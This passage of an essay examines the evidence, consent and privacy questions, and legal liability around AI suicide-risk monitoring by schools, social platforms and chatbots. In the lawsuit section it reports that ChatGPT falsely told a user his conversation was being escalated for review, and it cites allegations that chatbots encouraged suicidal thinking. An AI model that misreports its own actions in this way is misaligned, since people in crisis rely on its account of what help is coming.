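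Even in a case like this, nobody can know what would have happened without the alert. The student might have died, survived an attempt, or told a friend that evening. A company therefore can't work out how many deaths it has prevented by counting such cases. It would need to compare the monitored students with a similar group who weren't monitored, and companies' counts include no such group. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group critical of school surveillance, argues in *Digital Dystopia* that companies have marketed their products to schools as highly effective without independent evidence.

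### What RAND's interviews found

RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on school monitoring in December 2023, which a journal reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). In what they called a preliminary examination, the researchers interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others, and found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

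According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health care providers described students at imminent risk whom the software had identified and the school's other programmes would have missed. This supports Clements's account and is good evidence that monitoring sometimes helps. But people remember dramatic rescues more easily than students who were flagged and got no useful help, so interviews are a poor way to compare how often each happens.

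The interviews also revealed harm. In an essay for TIME, three of the RAND researchers describe a school that suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of arranging a meeting with a counsellor. They also found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the local police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available to read them. Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) concluded in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they had been at risk, or looked for at-risk students whom the software had missed.

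### Why the Bark study is not evidence of prevention

In *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021), Sumner, Ferguson and other researchers from the CDC and the monitoring company Bark used Bark's data. They identified 227 students whose school accounts had produced a severe alert, meaning a statement about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. Bark's reviewers had confirmed that each statement was about the student who wrote it. The researchers matched each student with five others at the same school who had been equally active online, then compared what Bark's software had flagged earlier on both groups' accounts.

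Students who later had a severe alert had more earlier flags for depression, bullying, sexual content and profanity. The odds of a severe alert were about 79 times as high for students with five or more of the study's eight kinds of flag as for students with none, though the true figure could be anywhere from 34 to 180.

Because severe alerts are rare, even a ratio that large does not give a strong prediction. If one in 10,000 students with no earlier flags has a severe alert, about 80 in 10,000 students with five or more kinds of flag will have one. More than 99% of these apparently high-risk students would have none.

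The study measured further Bark alerts, although its title refers to suicide-related behaviours. The researchers had no hospital records or deaths to compare with the alerts, and they made no causal claim. Bark's software produced both the earlier flags and the later alert, so part of the association may reflect how freely students write on school accounts. A teenager who swears in a school email may also be more willing to mention self-harm in one than an equally distressed classmate who is more guarded. The researchers adjusted for how much each student did online, but not for how candid they were.

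The small number of cases also suggests that the software misses many attempts. The study used ten months of data, and Bark's tools covered more than five million children around that time. By SAMHSA's figures, even 100,000 adolescents would include about 2,400 who attempted suicide in ten months. Unless the study drew on a tiny fraction of Bark's users, most of those who attempted suicide never wrote anything that set off a severe alert.

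Even a perfect association between alerts and suicide attempts would not show that monitoring prevents suicide. If every student with a severe alert attempted suicide the following week, the software would have predicted the attempts very well but prevented none of them. To show prevention, the researchers would have had to compare schools that acted on the alerts with similar schools that didn't, or different responses to the same kind of alert.

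### Evidence from clinics

Health services have tested similar systems more thoroughly. Since 2017 the US Department of Veterans Affairs has run a programme called REACH VET. Each month, a model uses patients' health records to identify the 0.1% at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator passes their names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment and contact the patient to ask whether they need more help.

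McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) evaluated REACH VET in *JAMA Network Open*. They used a more elaborate form of difference-in-differences, with patients just below the cut-off as one comparison group. After the programme began, the patients it selected attended more outpatient appointments, and more of them had a safety plan, a written plan for getting through a crisis. They also had fewer psychiatric admissions, emergency visits and recorded suicide attempts. The researchers found no clear effect on deaths.

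The drop in recorded attempts is encouraging, especially because clinicians who contact patients more often tend to hear about more attempts. But the veterans were already patients, and the clinicians had their records and could change their treatment. A school that receives an alert on a Saturday may have none of these advantages, so a similar benefit there seems unlikely.

An alert also has to get the doctor's attention. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of telling doctors that a suicide risk model had flagged a patient. Doctors in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center either saw a pop-up that interrupted their work or could find the same information in the patient's electronic chart. They decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits without one.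 The trial measured only what the doctors did and was far too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts.

The most sobering result comes from a trial of nearly 19,000 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022, *JAMA*). The researchers randomly assigned them to usual care, an offer of regular contact with a care manager, or an offer of a short online course in coping skills. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves seriously enough to appear in medical or death records, compared with 3.3% of the care manager group and 3.9% of the online course group. The difference between the online course and usual-care groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

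Nobody knows why offering the course was followed by more self-harm. Many patients never took it up, and some may have felt that an automated invitation was a poor substitute for a person. The course used well-regarded techniques, and most clinicians would have expected it to be harmless at worst. Platforms therefore can't assume that a response to a flag is harmless because it seems kind.

### How large a trial would have to be

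Only 45 people died by self-harm in the whole of Simon and colleagues' trial, too few to compare the groups. Other trials will have the same difficulty because suicide is so rare. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who would die without monitoring and p₂ is the share who would die with it. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance that the trial detects a real effect and a 5% chance that it finds one when none exists.

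Take the rate of 10.3 suicides per 100,000 young people a year, and suppose that monitoring reduces it by 20%.

- p₁ is 0.000103 and p₂ is 0.0000824.
- The sum in the square brackets is about 0.000185, and multiplying it by 7.84 gives 0.00145.
- The difference between p₁ and p₂ is 0.0000206, and its square is about 0.00000000042.
- Dividing the first result by the second gives about 3.4 million people in each group, or 6.9 million in total.

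With that many people, researchers would expect about 353 deaths in one group and 282 in the other. Suicide attempts are much more common, so researchers who count attempts can run a far smaller trial. The table gives the total number of young people they would have to follow for a year.

| Outcome | Yearly rate without monitoring | To detect a 20% fall | To detect a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 10.3 per 100,000 | 6.9 million | 119 million |
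| Suicide attempt reported in a survey | 2.9% | 24,000 | 410,000 |

A trial able to detect a 5% fall in deaths would need nearly twice as many people as there are Americans aged 10 to 24. Following the same students for three years would cut the number needed to about a third. But researchers would probably have to assign whole schools instead of individual students. Because students at the same school resemble each other, that could easily double the number needed.

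The large companies could still manage the easier version. Several monitor millions of students, and 6.9 million people is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A chatbot company's main difficulty would be finding out which users had died, because it would have to match them with death records, and many have never given it their real names.

### Trials that schools and platforms could run

Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial of suicide prevention, called SEYLE, with 11,110 pupils at 168 schools in ten European countries. Some schools taught pupils about mental health and how to help one another, some trained teachers to recognise pupils at risk, and some used questionnaires to identify such pupils and invited them to see a professional. A year later, 0.7% of pupils in the schools that taught pupils about mental health had made a new suicide attempt, compared with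 1.5% in the control schools. Neither of the other approaches had a statistically significant effect.

Like monitoring, the questionnaire approach finds individuals at risk and refers them for help. Its failure doesn't prove that software would fail, because software, unlike a single questionnaire, can detect a crisis on the night it happens. But a school with money for only one programme has better evidence for the classes. More recently, *Text Messaging to Extend School-Based Suicide Prevention* (Pisani, Wyman and colleagues, 2024) reported a pilot randomised trial that added text messages to an existing school programme.

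Districts that have bought monitoring software could draw lots to decide which schools switch it on this autumn and which wait a year. Every school would get the software, and the waiting schools would provide a fair comparison until then. Anonymous surveys could ask students in both groups about suicidal thoughts and attempts, and whether they would go to an adult at school for help. Students should answer on paper or on their own phones, since they may be less honest on a monitored laptop.

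Hospital records are a useful addition but could mislead if researchers relied on them alone. A student may go to hospital because of an alert after an attempt that would otherwise have stayed secret. Monitoring would then seem to increase self-harm when it had only caused more of it to be recorded.

A school or platform could also randomise how it responds to a flag. In a school, anyone who seemed to be in immediate danger would get urgent help and stay out of the trial. Of the remaining flagged students, one group might get a private message from a counsellor and another a call to their parents. Researchers would then compare how many were receiving care a month later, how many harmed themselves and how many wished the school had left them alone. The Koko trial of helpline messages worked in much the same way.

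A third design compares people just above and just below the alert threshold, so it needs no random assignment. If software sends an alert for scores above 0.70, students who score 0.71 are probably almost identical to those who score 0.69, but only the first group gets a response. Any later difference between the groups is therefore likely to come from the response. The company has to keep the scores of people it didn't flag, and the result applies only to borderline cases, but those are the cases in which schools and platforms most need to know whether responding helps.

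All these designs depend on information that schools and companies rarely collect or share. CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students* reports that RAND recommended that schools track what happens to students after an alert and that developers share data for evaluation. Students and staff would also have to accept the research. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* reports that when researchers showed high school students and staff a prototype that monitored social media for suicide risk, both groups saw advantages in more individual support, but worries about private messages reduced enthusiasm for using it widely. A trial that asks families for permission and publishes its results, good or bad, is more likely to win their support than another count of students saved.

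## Consent and privacy

Most people whose messages a suicide detector scans have agreed to it only by accepting a company's terms, or because a parent signed a school form. That one agreement usually covers four things:

- Scanning: software scores what the person writes.
- Reading: a reviewer opens the flagged text.
- Telling: the company or school informs someone else, such as a parent or friend.
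- Visiting: police or another service come to the door.

A student's agreement to one step of detection or intervention is weak evidence that she accepts the next. She might not mind software checking her essays but hate the thought of a stranger reading her diary. She might be glad for her aunt to hear that she is struggling but be terrified of a police visit. The later steps are also harder to undo, because a company can delete a score but can't make a parent forget what they have learned.

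### What each setting asks for

| Setting | Scanning | Reading | Telling | Visiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, outside the EU | Terms of service | Terms of service | Terms of service; alerts to parents need supervision tools | Terms of service |
| School accounts | Default enrolment; parents sign a technology form | Same form | Same form | Same form, which may mention visits |
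| ChatGPT, adults | Terms of service | Terms of service | Separate opt-in (Trusted Contact) | OpenAI doesn't list police calls among its responses to self-harm |
| ChatGPT, teenagers | Terms of service | Terms of service | Teenager and parent link their accounts | Unclear |

When Facebook expanded its detection in 2017, WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU. Here's why* reported that users in the United States and elsewhere would have no way to opt out, which meant that anyone who objected could only stop posting.

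Families often don't know that a school is monitoring their children. In The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, parents said their schools had either not disclosed the software or buried the disclosure in long technology forms. Katy Pearce, a professor who studies technology in authoritarian states, told reporters Bryan and Lurye that she didn't remember reading about Seattle's monitoring software in the form she signed for her son's laptop. Most other parents probably overlooked it too if she did.

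Families who learn of the monitoring may be unable to refuse it, and a consent form they can't decline gives them notice at best. The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, had used Gaggle for years before Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers, learned of it. He had asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school, and the district refused.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, argues that a school's computers are the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration. That is a reasonable answer to a student who has her own phone and laptop, but not to one who does everything on the school's computer.

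Trusted Contact is unusual because users consent separately to having someone alerted. They still agree to have their chats scanned and read by accepting the general terms, and few seem to realise what that includes. According to Cox, hundreds of contractors read real chats to improve OpenAI's models. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, though it admits that some get through. One person who works with the chats said they didn't think users knew that people read them.

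### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free Twitter app, on 29 October 2014. The app searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber links to the tweet and to advice on offering support. Subscribers had chosen to receive these emails, but nobody had asked the people they followed for permission or told them their tweets were being searched.

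Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the following March. Subscribers chose whom to monitor, so an alert could go to someone the writer would not have wanted to receive it. Much of the criticism came from people with mental health problems who relied on Twitter for company and support. According to Samaritans, they feared that people would censor their tweets and that bullies would use the alerts. A petition against the app warned that stalkers would learn exactly when a target was at their lowest.

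Samaritans had argued that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, disagreed in a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full. It said that an email from a respected charity about someone's distress carries far more weight than the tweet. Samaritans had also stored a count of flags against individual accounts and had not carried out a full privacy assessment. The regulator concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law.

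The letter repeats a media claim that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every real one. It's unclear how anyone arrived at that number. The regulator knew of no complaints of harm, but the app ran for only nine days and most people it flagged would never have found out.

The argument that anyone may monitor public posts has returned in schools, where some companies scan students' social media. Burke and Bloss (2020), in *Social Media Surveillance in Schools*, respond that teenagers who post publicly aren't writing with school staff in mind. Staff can punish a student and may misread slang or a joke that her friends would understand.

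### Why Facebook left out the European Union

In November 2017, Facebook excluded the EU, where it had about 250 million users, from the rollout of its suicide prevention AI and wouldn't confirm why. Ashley Winton, a lawyer quoted in VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe*, said that European law would require a company to get explicit consent before processing data to conclude that someone was depressed. A year later, Facebook itself cited data protection laws that restrict the collection of health details, according to Advisory Board, a healthcare research firm.

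The main law is now the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 9 bans the processing of health data unless one of a few exceptions applies. Paul Bernal, a law lecturer, told WIRED that Facebook would create new sensitive data by flagging someone as a suicide risk. By that reasoning, the ban would cover the flag even if the original post never mentioned health.

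Three of the exceptions might cover suicide detection:

- Explicit consent. Facebook could have offered detection to people who chose it, but would have reached only those people.
- Vital interests. A company may process health data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. An unconscious person clearly qualifies. Someone typing a sad post usually doesn't, and nor do the millions of others whose posts the software has to scan to find it.
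- Public interest. This exception needs a basis in EU or national law, as well as safeguards for the people affected.

The vital interests exception fits an emergency call about a suicide attempt in progress much better than it fits the scanning that led to the call. Facebook relied on public interest instead.

In early 2019 Facebook took its plan to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. The software would identify users at risk, and Facebook would pass their details to police and voluntary organisations. The commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) records that it had doubts about the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first. Helen Dixon, the commissioner, said in The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) that the project needed more analysis, and Facebook agreed to do more work. The regulator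 had raised similar doubts before Facebook used any automated detection. IAPP's *Commissioner to investigate suicide alert plan* (2013) reports that the regulator was asking what legal basis, if any, allowed Facebook to share details of worrying profiles with Samaritans.

In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the software in the EU only to remove posts that broke its rules, and the regulator had no significant concerns. Instagram's head explained in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) that under this arrangement the software could hide a post from recommendations, or delete it if its confidence was very high, but couldn't send it to a reviewer who might offer help. According to The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content*, a person could review a post in the EU only if another user had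 reported it.

This is an odd compromise for someone who is suicidal. The software still scans their post and may delete it, which could stop a friend from seeing it, but nobody checks on them. The compromise protects other users from upsetting content and the writer from a mistaken police visit, but the writer loses the chance of help.

To show what the EU was missing, Mosseri said that software had detected more than 80% of the accounts that the company escalated to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. Friends might have reported some of those people later, and the figure doesn't show how many of them needed help. But it suggests that a system based only on users' reports would miss many cases that reviewers consider urgent.

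Meta began sending flagged British posts to reviewers in April 2022, after long discussions with the health department and the data protection regulator. The EU was still excluded, even though Britain had kept the GDPR's rules after Brexit, so the text of Article 9 can't fully explain the exclusion. British law also allows some use of health data to safeguard people at risk when asking for their consent isn't practical, which may have made the difference. Meta now says it uses the technology to get help to people "in many countries", without listing them.

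### Leaks and unexpected uses

Every flag creates a sensitive record about the person flagged. In Vancouver, Washington, the school district's monitoring software, Gaggle, saved a screenshot of whatever triggered each alert. When reporters asked what kinds of content the software flagged, district staff sent them links to the screenshots without realising that they had no password protection. This gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents with the names still visible. Anyone else with the links could have opened them.

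Gaggle has since changed its system to require a login to view a screenshot after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then because school staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to read them quickly. But many apps provide quick access while still requiring a fingerprint or a short code.

Monitoring can also breach confidentiality that other people have promised. One of the Vancouver screenshots showed a survey whose unknown author had promised students confidentiality. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised the same for an assignment on mental health, and Gaggle then alerted school officials to what one student had written. A classmate said that nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known about the software.

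Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company that used them to develop software for customer service staff. The charity owned part of Loris, which had promised it a share of revenue, and the two had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half, according to Silicon Republic.

The charity Crisis Text Line said that everyone who texted it had agreed to data sharing, because its automatic first reply included the terms of service. In the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the privacy researcher Jennifer King doubts that people in crisis can meaningfully consent this way. The charity ended its data-sharing arrangement with Loris in January 2022, days after Politico reported it, and said that Loris had accessed no data since early 2020. There is no sign that anyone identified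 a texter from the data. EPIC (2022), an American privacy group, argued that commercial use of such messages was wrong however carefully the charity had anonymised them.

*Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022) is an account by a board member who voted for the organisation's data-sharing arrangement with Loris and later saw it as a mistake. In it, danah boyd writes that nobody in crisis reads legal terms, so the board couldn't treat them as real permission. But boyd still defends some uses of texters' messages without explicit consent, including training counsellors and deciding whom to answer first when too many people are waiting, because refusing to learn from past conversations would fail the next person who texts.

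Someone who asks a crisis line for help would probably accept, if asked later, that counsellors learned from the conversation how to help others. Few would expect it to be used to improve how a shop handles complaints. Before a company uses stored suicide flags for advertising, product research or anything else, it could ask whether the people flagged would accept that use.

Koko, the peer-support service that ran the trial of helpline messages, has drawn criticism for several experiments:

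- In January 2017, it released a bot onto two Reddit forums without warning or an opt-in. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* reports that angry users soon drove it off.
- In early 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that about 4,000 people had received support written with the help of GPT-3, an AI model. Edwards reported in Ars Technica that Koko hadn't told them first. Morris told Gizmodo that the sign-up process had explained it and that each message carried a note about the bot. If so, Koko hid much less than the headlines suggested.
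- In a separate study of crisis resources for young people at risk, Koko took users' consent from its long privacy policy, as Motherboard reported.

Asked about that study, Morris said that ethics boards often exempt researchers from obtaining consent for very good reasons, according to Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023). Such exemptions can be reasonable, since a long consent form could drive away someone who needs a phone number, and comparing two versions of a helpful message carries little risk. But these reasons justify an exemption only if an independent board has weighed the risks of the particular study.

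### What pupils, parents and people at risk accept

Young people are less keen on monitoring than the adults who choose it. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2019 survey of 529 Americans about schools that monitor students' social media. The table gives respondents' average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

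| Group | People surveyed | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults aged 18 to 22 | 206 | 3.8 |
| Parents | 205 | 4.9 |
| Teachers | 77 | 4.9 |
| School administrators | 41 | 4.8 |

Young adults' views were among the most polarised, and supporters in every group tended to mention safety at school. People who weren't heterosexual were less supportive, which fits the evidence that alerts have outed students. The survey is only a rough guide to opinions about suicide alerts today, because it covered violence and bullying as well as mental health and took place before the pandemic, when school laptops became common in most homes.

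Parents who have received an alert are often glad of it. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed 217 American parents soon after MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones, warned them about suicide risk. For 32% of them, the alert was the first they knew of the risk. Most of the common reactions were kind, such as telling the child they loved them and asking to hear more. And 72% said the alert had brought them closer to their child.

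That is the best evidence so far that an alert to a parent can go well, but it comes from a favourable group, parents who had paid for the app and volunteered for the study. The researchers left out 73 others who weren't at all concerned after reading the alert, so the results don't cover most false alarms. They also didn't ask the children, who may start hiding their messages even when the parent feels closer to them.

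Evidence from people who have been suicidal is even more limited. The focus groups that Ursula Whiteside described to NPR wanted to choose their own contact while thinking clearly, and the people who objected to Radar wanted a say in who was watching them. Both groups accepted that friends could help but objected to somebody else making the choice. A few focus groups and a Twitter protest can't represent everyone who has been suicidal, and people who were grateful for an unexpected rescue had less reason to join either.

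### Whether monitoring makes people hide suicidal thoughts

Many young people hide suicidal thoughts from their parents even without monitoring software. Research cited in the MMGuardian study found that 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told a parent. Their reasons included fear of worrying the family and of ending up in hospital.

Monitoring may make this worse. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, six in ten students said they would be uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online if they knew someone was monitoring them. Students in studies of school security cameras thought that risky behaviour often just moved to places with fewer cameras. Many people in Koko's helpline trial avoided crisis services because they feared the police.

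None of this measures how many people stay silent about suicide because of monitoring. The survey asked about feelings in general, and what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. Some evidence suggests that students still disclose problems when they are monitored. More than 1,000 of the Vancouver documents contained something that Gaggle had flagged for suicide, and the student in Highline who may have been trafficked deliberately used the software to reach staff. But many students don't know that their school monitors them, so their openness doesn't show that they accept monitoring.

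Schools have an incentive to say little about detection software, because it probably works best on students who don't know about it. Suppose that 100 students would write something revealing this year and that the software would flag 80 of them. If a clear warning leads 30 of the 100 to keep quiet, the software flags only 56. The school could keep the other 24 alerts by saying little, but only until the first student is called to the office and tells her friends. After that, students may feel deceived as well as watched, and may trust the counsellor less. It seems better to tell students at the start and accept the loss of some alerts.

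A district could measure whether monitoring discourages students from disclosing suicidal thoughts by announcing it at different schools on different dates. Anonymous surveys before and after each announcement would show whether fewer students with suicidal thoughts had told anyone. If students merely stopped writing about these thoughts on school laptops and told a friend or a crisis line instead, the change would do little harm.

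### Acting without consent in an emergency

The argument for sending help to someone during a suicide attempt is similar to the argument for treating an unconscious patient without permission, which assumes that the patient would want to live. A suicidal crisis can distort a person's judgement and often passes quickly, while death is permanent. Someone who survives can still make other choices, even if they are angry about the rescue. Facebook took this position when it said it had decided to "err on the side" of getting resources to people quickly.

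The objection from autonomy is that people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, homes and private thoughts, even when others think they are deciding badly. Adults can refuse treatment for a fatal illness. Thinking about suicide doesn't by itself make somebody incapable of deciding, and many people live with such thoughts for years and know what helps them. A person who has been through a frightening involuntary admission may have good reasons to refuse another. Marks takes the objection furthest and proposes that suicide prediction should be opt-in, with a clear way to leave and delete one's information.

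The emergency argument is convincing when there is plainly an emergency, but most flags don't concern one, so it is a much weaker defence of the whole system. A doctor may treat an unconscious stranger in the street, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to search every house for unconscious people. Supporters of scanning can rightly reply that some emergencies would go unseen without it, as in the case of the girl in Neosho whose mother was asleep. This doesn't make a vague message an emergency, but it is a reason to allow scanning with strict limits on what follows.

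### Advance consent

A middle course is to let people decide while they are well what others may do in a crisis. Many US states recognise psychiatric advance directives, documents in which people set out the treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. A platform could ask separately for permission to scan a user's posts, have a person review them, tell a contact and call the police. A woman who has had depression might allow scanning and human review, name her sister as a contact, and allow a call to the police only if she appears to be attempting suicide. Trusted Contact is a narrow version that covers only telling a contact.

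Advance consent raises a problem when people change their minds. Suppose a user names her sister as a contact in March, then deletes her from the app during a crisis in June. ChatGPT treats the June decision as final. The March decision may better reflect what she wants, but an app that ignored the deletion could leave someone unable to remove a contact who had become abusive. An app could let her choose in advance to delay any removal by 24 hours, while still letting her replace the contact immediately.

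Refusals are harder to handle. A company can easily respect a request not to involve the police when a message is ambiguous, but if the same person is streaming an attempt, most companies would call for help anyway. Companies should say this on the form so that nobody relies on a promise they won't keep. They can still ask the dispatcher to send a clinician.

The biggest weakness of an opt-in scheme is that the people most at risk may never enrol. Some feel like a burden or have nobody to name, and others have never been suicidal before and see no reason to fill in a form. If 5% of the people who reach a crisis have enrolled, even a perfect scheme cannot help the other 95%. Offering the choice to every user at sign-up would increase enrolment, but many people would skip the screen.

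If someone has made no plan for a crisis, a service can ask for consent when it detects a risk. Even people who would never make such a plan may say yes. A chatbot can say that it is worried and offer to connect the person to a counsellor or help them write to a friend. *Acceptability and Feasibility of “Village,” a Digital Communication App for Young People* describes a New Zealand app that took this approach. Young people with low mood or suicidal thoughts used it to get support from chosen family and friends. If the app detected a risky message, they could choose to be connected to a telephone helpline, and the researchers did not pass their information to outside agencies.

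## Legal liability and what it leads platforms to do

If an app contacts a helpline only with the user's agreement, as Village did, its maker could be sued when a user refuses and later dies. This risk can influence where a company sets its threshold for flagging users, how it responds to a flag and whether it looks for signs of suicide risk at all.

### Who can sue, and for what

Many of the suits against chatbot companies come from bereaved families. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the claims that these and similar suits usually make:

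- Strict product liability: a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused harm. The family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.
- Negligence: the company owed the person a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions.
- Failure to warn: the company didn't tell users or parents about a danger it knew of or should have known of.
- Breach of consumer protection law: for example, the company advertised the product as safer than it was.

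If someone has died, a wrongful death claim lets close relatives seek compensation for their own loss.

Survivors can sue too. A man with bipolar disorder alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). A North Carolina couple have sued Google over the Gemini chatbot on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

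Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI will struggle to satisfy both complaints, because finding more suicidal children means analysing more of what children write.

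### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14 after allegedly becoming attached to one of the characters. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had licensed its technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused the death.

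Character.AI had argued that product liability law didn't apply because its app was a service. Conway's order treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under this approach, a missing age check could be a defect, but a character's opinions could not. Conway was also "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to Courthouse News, so she left the company's free speech defence for later.

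In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction between design and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is serious when a family complains about a chatbot's replies, but weaker when it complains that the company had no reviewers and no way to alert a parent, since a court can assess those choices without judging any opinion the chatbot expressed.

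In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the case, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, so no jury decided it. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

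### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits over ChatGPT followed in November. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to bring twelve cases, including the Raines', before a single judge. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until the new judge was appointed. ChatGPT had falsely told one of the other plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, that it was escalating his conversation for review.

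OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. American courts have traditionally, with exceptions, treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. The family therefore has to show that Raine would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, which is as hard to establish as a monitoring company's claim that an alert saved someone's life.

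In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI therefore has to defend similar claims in state and federal courts at once. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to join the San Francisco proceedings.

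### Immunity for posts and for chatbot replies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, gives social networks a defence that chatbot companies may lack. It bars most civil claims that treat an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. Facebook would probably use this defence if a family sued it for missing their son's suicidal post. The law can also cover automated features. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites a 2019 appeal ruling that protected a website's group recommendations and notifications.

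ChatGPT writes its own replies. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that the law won't protect a company when ChatGPT creates the unlawful content. Reason raises the possible counterargument that developers can't predict every reply, so the law might treat the chatbot as a separate speaker. But a chatbot has no money to pay damages, and the law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that immunity for false statements by AI would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

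Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 as a defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that companies prefer to win on other grounds rather than risk a ruling that removes its protection.

If Cox is right, a chatbot company faces more legal risk from a missed case than a social network does. But liability can't be the only reason companies look for suicide risk, because Facebook began automated detection in 2017, when Section 230 already protected it from most suits over missed cases.

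### The therapist's duty to warn

American law doesn't usually require people to protect a stranger from harm, but therapists are an exception. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as warning them or calling the police. Many other states have adopted some version of this duty.

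In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo discusses planned violence and asks whether such a duty should apply when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

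The duty to warn is harder to apply to suicide, because the person in danger is the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn his suicidal patient's parents, though he still had to treat the risk with reasonable care. Ten years later, in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the state's Supreme Court found that church counsellors who weren't therapists had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional.

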